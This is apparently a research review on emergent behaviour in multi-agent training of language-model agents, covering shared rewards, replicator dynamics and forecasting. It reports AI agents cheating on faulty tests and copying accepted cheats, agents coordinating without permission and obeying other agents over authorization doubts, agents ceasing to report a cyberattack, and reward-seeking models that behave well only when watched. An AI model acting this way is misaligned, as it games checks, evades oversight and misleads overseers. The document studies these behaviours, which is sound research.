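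Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team answered 66.7% of problems correctly, compared with 48.8% for its best member. Giving that member about as much computation as the whole team raised its score to 58.7%. When the members worked separately, at least one of them answered correctly on only 59.0% of problems. In one case, three models initially gave wrong answers, but o3-mini had the right idea, DeepSeek-V3 corrected its count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result.

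The gains were largest on benchmarks where the team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. A second team produced at least one correct answer to 87.9% of its knowledge and logic questions but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%. These experiments show that agents can learn to coordinate better, but they don't test willingness to help, because no member could gain by holding back.

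### Training on one shared reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, and they communicate through a message board. If $R_{i,k}$ is the reward from agent $k$'s actions in attempt $i$, all $N_i$ agents learn from the total:

$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N_i} R_{i,k}$$

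The training program compares 16 attempts at the same task. If an attempt scores above average, the program makes everything its agents did more likely, without estimating how much each agent contributed.

Over 200 training steps, the share of teams in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The share in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. The reward didn't specify either behaviour, but the designers did supply the chief executive and penalise teams for hiring too few agents.

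Zarov and colleagues then tested whether this carried over to games outside the training set. In an eight-player stag hunt, at least six players had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing hare guaranteed four tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the risk that others wouldn't join in, but they didn't talk more about self-interest.

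In another game, agents could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. At step 50 of training, they contributed about half of what they had. This rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. The option to punish therefore had a larger and steadier effect on contributions than further training.

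In a third test, eight crew members were running out of air, and two had to sacrifice themselves by leaving so that the others could survive. Enough agents left in every run at every checkpoint except the last, where the whole crew ran out of air in 2 of 30 runs because most of the agents chosen by lot refused to leave. Agents chosen by lot agreed to leave 61% of the time at step 50 and 68% at step 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

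Cooperation within the group also didn't extend to people outside it. In a scenario where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, the trained agents always refused. But the share of runs in which any of them reported the attack to the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end of training. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they didn't test that explanation.

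This is the best available evidence on shared rewards, but it has two important gaps. The earliest test came after 50 training steps, so the results don't show how the model behaved before group training. The researchers also didn't train the same model alone on the same tasks, so some of the changes may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from sharing the reward.

### How cheating spreads through a team

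Agents that learn from their teammates can also pick up bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. Vaid told them to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

When working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

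There are two plausible reasons for the copying. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and it also shows how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both:

- Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had no cheat to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.
- When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

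Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the earlier cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

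The habit lasted only in some settings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference was small when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

All of these agents used released models whose weights stayed fixed. A group can therefore develop shared behaviour during a task without being trained as a group, although the models' developers may have used group training before release.

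### Why did OpenAI's agents coordinate?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated without permission, and some gave up their own score for the group. Sharing information is fairly easy to explain, since an agent stuck on a hard task can benefit from what others have found, but reinforcement learning on individual scores should discourage an agent from giving up its own.

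In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the unsanctioned communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. Some of its training tasks let models delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. During training, OpenAI also found rare cases of communication between agents that didn't have these features, and serious cases became more common over one training run.

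The behaviour increased during training, but the multi-agent tasks may not have caused it. If communicating helped agents succeed on tasks they were supposed to do alone, those tasks could have reinforced it directly. OpenAI's explanation also accounts for the communication better than the sacrifices, because agents can learn to communicate without learning to put the group first.

Some outside commentators have proposed that the agents had trained on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each have a 0.1 chance of solving their own task. The expected number of solutions is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If one gives up its own answer to explore, and what it learns raises the others' chances to 0.3, the expected number becomes

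$$0 + 4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$$

| | Agent keeps its answer | Agent gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected individual reward** | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Expected group reward** | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Training on individual reward discourages the sacrifice. Training on the group's total reward encourages it, in this example, as long as it raises the other agents' chances above 0.125. The reward doesn't have to be fully shared. Under the formula OpenAI used for Dota 2, any team spirit value above about 0.42 would be enough.

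An agent trained this way might keep making such sacrifices in an evaluation where agents no longer share a reward, because training reinforced the habit. But agents can learn this habit only if they have scores of their own to lose during training, and a helper that only does part of another agent's task has no separate answer to give up.

A rival explanation is that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings. If a helper is rewarded when the agent directing it succeeds, it may earn that reward by doing what it is told, even if it doesn't understand the wider goal. It might later obey messages from unfamiliar agents too. In one example from OpenAI that fits this explanation, an agent hesitated because it thought an action might be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised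 instructions.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions when the benefit to the group and the instruction to help are varied separately:

| Situation | If shared reward is the cause | If instruction-following is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefit to the group, no instruction | Agents make the sacrifice | Agents keep their score |
| No benefit to the group, clear instruction | Agents keep their score | Agents make the sacrifice |

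The incident doesn't settle the matter because agents showed both patterns. Pappu and colleagues describe an agent that assigned work and appointed recruiters to find others willing to risk failing their own tasks. Investigators also found agents that made sacrifices on their own initiative and said they did so to benefit the group. Both causes may have contributed, and an agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

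Malenfant's game could provide a cleaner test, because experimenters can vary an agent's share of the reward while keeping its partner's behaviour fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help at a loss, which is some evidence that it has no general habit of sacrifice. But a different, internal model was mainly responsible for the July incident, and an agent may behave differently when the payoffs are stated explicitly.

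The most informative experiment would train copies of the same model on the same tasks with three kinds of reward: each agent's own score, the group's total, and the success of the agent giving the instructions. Testing the copies in the situations above would show whether either of the last two rewards produces sacrifice, and what triggers it. It wouldn't establish what happened at OpenAI, which hasn't published how it divided rewards among agents during training.

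## How far can emergent behaviour be predicted?

Researchers can often predict how skilled an agent will become, and in small games they can sometimes predict whether learners will cooperate. They have rarely predicted a particular strategy before seeing it, and they have little basis for predicting what trained agents will do in a new setting. Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict cooperation, because agents with identical rewards can learn to cooperate or not depending on how they start out.

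### Four kinds of prediction

Researchers can try to predict how skilled agents will become overall, whether they will cooperate or defect, which strategy they will use, or how they will behave in a setting they didn't train in. A prediction made before training is more informative than an explanation found afterwards, because anyone who knows the result can pick an explanation that fits. For example, Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. They attributed the difference to which skill was harder to learn in each game. This explanation is plausible, but it would have more support if it had correctly predicted the result in a third game.

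Overall skill seems easiest to forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dominant part of the change in a model's parameters grows linearly during training. Its method extrapolates the final change from a short early stretch of training, and the resulting models kept over 96% of the reasoning performance of fully trained ones. The pattern held for 13 models and 10 learning algorithms.

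That work concerned reasoning, not games between learners. When opponents also learn, an agent's win rate can stay at 50% while both sides improve. It can also rise against the latest opponent while the agent only cycles through old strategies. A small trial run can also miss a whole stage of learning. In hide-and-seek, agents trained with small batches never reached the fourth phase, so their results showed no sign of it.

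Forecasts of cooperation have worked where someone could calculate what each action would earn. Hamilton's rule, which is decades older than Rosseau and colleagues' experiment, gave roughly the level of relatedness at which their agents began to cooperate. Extrapolating from early results is less reliable. In Zarov and colleagues' experiment, contributions to a common fund rose sharply between steps 50 and 100 of training, but by step 150 they had dropped below where they started.

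Particular strategies have mostly come as a surprise. OpenAI didn't foresee some of the hide-and-seek strategies, and only after observing the behaviour did DeepMind explain why its capture-the-flag agents began following teammates and then stopped. Sometimes researchers can at least predict the range of possible outcomes. In the lever game, a self-play agent will almost certainly settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, but which one depends on chance.

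### Why the reward doesn't settle the outcome

In the stag hunt from the first section, a successful joint hunt pays each hunter 4, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and hare always pays 3. Suppose a large group of learners meet at random and a share $x$ of them hunt stag. Stag then pays $4x$ on average, so it beats hare only if

$$4x > 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > 0.75$$

Learners drift towards hunting stag if more than 75% of them already do, and towards hare otherwise. If hare pays 2 instead of 3, the threshold falls to 50%, even though cooperating pays the same and the best outcome is unchanged. Learners that start out choosing at random are far below the threshold in the original game. In the modified game they start right at it, so luck in the first few matches could decide the result.

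The number of players matters too, because when many must cooperate, a moderate loss of trust can make cooperation too risky for everyone. In Zarov and colleagues' hunt, at least six of eight players had to choose stag, so a player who chose it needed at least five of the other seven to do the same. If each does so independently with probability 0.98, this is almost certain. At 0.56, the rate their agents had fallen to by the end of training, the chance is only 34%. If a failed hunt earned nothing, a successful one would have to earn about 12 tokens to justify giving up the four guaranteed by hare.

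### Replicator dynamics

The drift towards stag or hare follows an equation from evolutionary biology known as replicator dynamics. If $x_a$ is the share of a population that uses strategy $a$, and $f_a$ is what that strategy earns on average, then

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt} = x_a\left(f_a - \sum_b x_b f_b\right)$$

Strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, and the others become rarer. For the stag hunt this gives

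$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$$

At $x = 0.8$ the right-hand side is 0.032, so stag spreads. At $x = 0.7$ it is −0.042, so stag declines.

The same equation can describe a single learner if $x$ stands for the probability that it chooses stag. With two separate learners, whose probabilities are $x$ and $y$, each one's progress depends on the other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4y-3), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(4x-3)$$

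No single threshold applies to each learner, because the outcome depends on where both start. If one starts out hunting stag 90% of the time and the other 60%, the second quickly learns to hunt stag more often, and both end up cooperating. If the second starts at 50%, the first gives up on stag too soon, and both end up hunting hare. With the first at 90%, the dividing line for the second is about 54%.

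Geng and colleagues derived this equation, with an added term for exploration, from a standard reinforcement-learning method. The derivation requires agents to learn what their actions are worth much faster than they change their behaviour. In the researchers' simulations without exploration, the learning rate for values was 100,000 times that for the policy.

Even when the equation holds, it may not allow long-range forecasts. Geng and colleagues studied a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In their variant, the players swap roles whenever the first player chooses heads. With no exploration and a discount factor of 0.95, learning became chaotic. Changing each starting probability by only 0.001 eventually sent the agents' policies down completely different paths. The simulated agents also followed the equation's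 predictions closely at first but later departed from them.

A small exploration bonus removed the chaos, and learners from ten different starting points all settled on choosing heads half the time. The designer's choice of settings therefore partly determines how predictable the outcome is.

The replicator equation only partly describes deep learning. It treats the probability of each action in each situation as a separate number, but a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what an agent learns in one room of a maze can change how it acts in another. The equation also can't introduce new strategies, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. We can use it to predict whether box surfing would spread among hiders and seekers that already know about it, but not whether any of them would discover it.

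Chance also makes emergent behaviour hard to predict. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Perez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) points out that exploration, the environment and the sampling of training data all add randomness, which makes training runs hard to compare. It notes that replicator dynamics often relies on averaging this randomness away. Near a threshold, averaging can hide the most important fact, that runs reach different outcomes. If half of all runs end in cooperation and half in defection, the average describes none of them. Weis and colleagues' A2C pairs split in this way.

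### Building a payoff table from trained agents

Nobody can write down the payoffs of capture the flag or Cleanup as a small table. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates such a table from matches between trained agents:

1. Researchers collect a set of trained policies, such as several that tend to cooperate and several that tend to defect.
2. They play every combination many times and record the average rewards.
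3. They treat the averages as the payoffs of an ordinary game in which each player chooses one of the policies.
4. They look for equilibria of this game, or use replicator dynamics to see which policies would spread.

Leibo and colleagues used small tables of this kind to check that Gathering and Wolfpack were social dilemmas, and policy-space response oracles build one repeatedly during training. As an invented example, suppose that matches between a cooperative and a selfish policy give these average rewards to the row player:

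| | Other is cooperative | Other is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 10 | 2 |
| **Selfish** | 8 | 5 |

This game is a stag hunt. If a fraction $x$ of the other agents use the cooperative policy, that policy earns $10x + 2(1-x)$ on average and the alternative earns $8x + 5(1-x)$, so the cooperative policy does better when $x > 0.6$.

The averages come from a limited number of matches, so they contain errors. Suppose each entry could be off by up to half a point. Universal cooperation and universal selfishness are both still equilibria, because errors of that size are too small to make switching worthwhile. More generally, if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, a player at an equilibrium of the estimated table can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another listed policy. But with half-point errors, the threshold between the two outcomes could be anywhere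 from 40% to 80%. The table is therefore much better for identifying the possible outcomes than for predicting which of them learners will reach.

The table also grows quickly, as it does with policy-space response oracles. Even if the players are interchangeable, eight players choosing among ten policies can produce 24,310 different combinations.

A more basic limitation is that the table contains only policies that someone has already trained. Researchers can make a real forecast by filling it with policies from small trial runs and using it to predict a larger one. But if agents in the larger run discover a new strategy, the old equilibria may no longer hold. Researchers can look for this problem by training a new agent against the predicted strategies to see whether it finds a better one.

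### Why a trait spreads during training

Recent research on language models examines more generally why training makes some traits more common and others less so. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the pressures on a trait quantitatively, so that researchers can measure and compare them instead of relying on verbal arguments. The researchers report confirming the framework across different training pipelines and models.

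A simple case shows the kind of quantity involved. Suppose a model shows a trait in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, and that attempts with the trait earn $g$ more reward on average. Under replicator dynamics, the trait spreads at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,g$$

If a model instead adjusts the log-odds of the trait by ordinary gradient steps, $p$ changes at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2 g$. The trait spreads in both cases if $g$ is positive, but its starting frequency affects the timing much more with gradient steps. Under replicator dynamics, a trait that starts in 0.01% of attempts takes twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 1%. With ordinary gradient steps it takes over 90 times as long, so a training run might end before the rarer trait becomes noticeable.

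A forecast of emergent behaviour needs to account for what the model does before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* is mainly about this, and "rich-get-richer" dynamics are among its central ideas. This matters more for language models because they start with habits from earlier training, whereas the capture-the-flag agents began by acting almost at random.

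In group training, $g$ may vary, because a trait's reward can depend on how many other agents share it. Hunting stag has a negative $g$ when rare and a positive $g$ when common. A trait like this could look harmless throughout a small trial, then spread rapidly once enough agents had it.

### Does the behaviour carry over to a new setting?

Two agents can behave identically in training for different reasons. One may help its teammates because training made helping a general habit, and another because it infers that its score depends on helping. Predicting what each agent will do in other settings requires knowing why it helps.

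Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers write two sets of artificial documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reverses these preferences.
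2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

They used documents because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions might disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both versions came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

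| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents affected more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's figure alone.

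On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on matters such as code style, even when users or developers wanted something else. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, later versions changed much less, so the models had not simply become easier to influence. In another experiment, teaching the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

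These results show that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but it may not grow in every run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, including its training data, so the failure doesn't refute the original result. But forecasters can't assume that a new model will show the same trend.

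Højmark and colleagues had reason to expect the trend in future models, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Further training should therefore make a model more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. They also warned that widening the range of training tasks may not prevent this, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend. If they are right, training with varied partners could still produce agents that cooperate only when they expect a reward.

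*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could cheat on a coding test but decide against it because a grader would probably catch it. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, expects such models to behave well under supervision and badly once they think graders are absent or easy to fool, and gives the July 2026 incident at OpenAI as an example. Reward-seeking could explain why agents broke into systems to improve their results, but it less easily explains why some agents gave up their own scores for the group.

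Højmark and colleagues' method could also test cooperation. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards team results and another copy that its grader rewards individual results, then put both in a social dilemma. If only the first cooperated, its cooperation would probably depend on what it had been taught about the grader. If both cooperated, researchers would have more reason to expect the behaviour to continue in new settings.

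Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the organisation now prioritises studying how misbehaviour arises, because evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". These evaluations can still suggest trends that a theory could explain.

### Can tests of single agents limit what a group might do?

Hammond and colleagues argue in their 2025 report on multi-agent risks that a group of agents isn't necessarily safe just because each agent is. This follows partly from their strict definition of emergent behaviour. If no agent shows a behaviour alone, testing agents separately can't reveal it. Their more important claim is that such behaviour is common or serious enough to matter.

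In Vaid's study of cheating, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. At the 7% rate, ten agents working independently would have a 52% chance of including at least one cheater, and on average fewer than one would cheat. If they could see each other's accepted cheats, nearly all of them could end up cheating, although nothing about the individual agents had changed. A prediction based only on the single-agent rate would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk.

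The main reply is that incentives and tests with unfamiliar partners can predict much of what groups do. GPT-5.6 Sol helped in Malenfant's tests only when helping raised its own score, and for agents like this the payoffs are a good guide to behaviour. Researchers can also detect Vaid's result without a large group, by showing a single agent a record in which a cheat was accepted and observing how it responds. On this view, the problem is that agents are tested in isolation, and the solution is to test each one in the situations that a group would create.

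This reply is convincing for situations that a tester can think of. Incentives are a weaker guide to agents such as Claude Fable 5, which helped at a loss in one of Malenfant's tests but rarely in another. Tests with unfamiliar partners can also mislead. In Hanabi, one self-play agent did well with partners from separate training runs but much worse with people. A fixed set of partners also won't include an opponent that trains to find an agent's weaknesses, like those that beat superhuman Go programs.

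The disagreement is partly about averages and worst cases. Good tests with varied partners can give a reasonable estimate of how a group will usually behave. They can't put an upper limit on how badly it might behave, because that would require knowing that the tests included every situation the group could face. The average may be enough for a football game, but not for agents with access to real computer systems.

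### What to record before training starts

Forecasts of emergent behaviour are hard to judge because researchers seldom write them down in advance. A useful record would include:

- each agent's reward, how much of it depends on other agents, the discount factor, and whether agents know when the game will end;
- how often the agents already show the behaviour before group training, and any threshold that the payoffs imply;
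- which partners and settings the agents will train with, and which the researchers will save for testing;
- how the researchers will measure cooperation, what level will count, and at which training step they will check;
- a probability for each possible outcome, including one for strategies that nobody has listed.

Fixing the training step in advance matters because results can change a lot between checkpoints. In Zarov and colleagues' contribution game, a researcher could report success by choosing step 100 or failure by choosing step 150.

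The record should also include the number of separate training runs. A single run that ends in cooperation is weak evidence that a second would. Even if ten out of ten runs end in cooperation, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successful runs, the limit is still about 10%. Researchers can rarely repeat a large experiment this many times, so forecasters may have to estimate the variation between runs from smaller experiments.

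The Brier score measures how accurate a forecast was once the results are known. It is the average of $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability of cooperation and $o$ is 1 for a run that ends in cooperation and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If 6 of 10 runs end in cooperation, a forecast of 80% scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 60% scores 0.24. The difference between 0.24 and 0.25 is small, so it would take forecasts for many different games to show that a theory predicts better than a coin flip.
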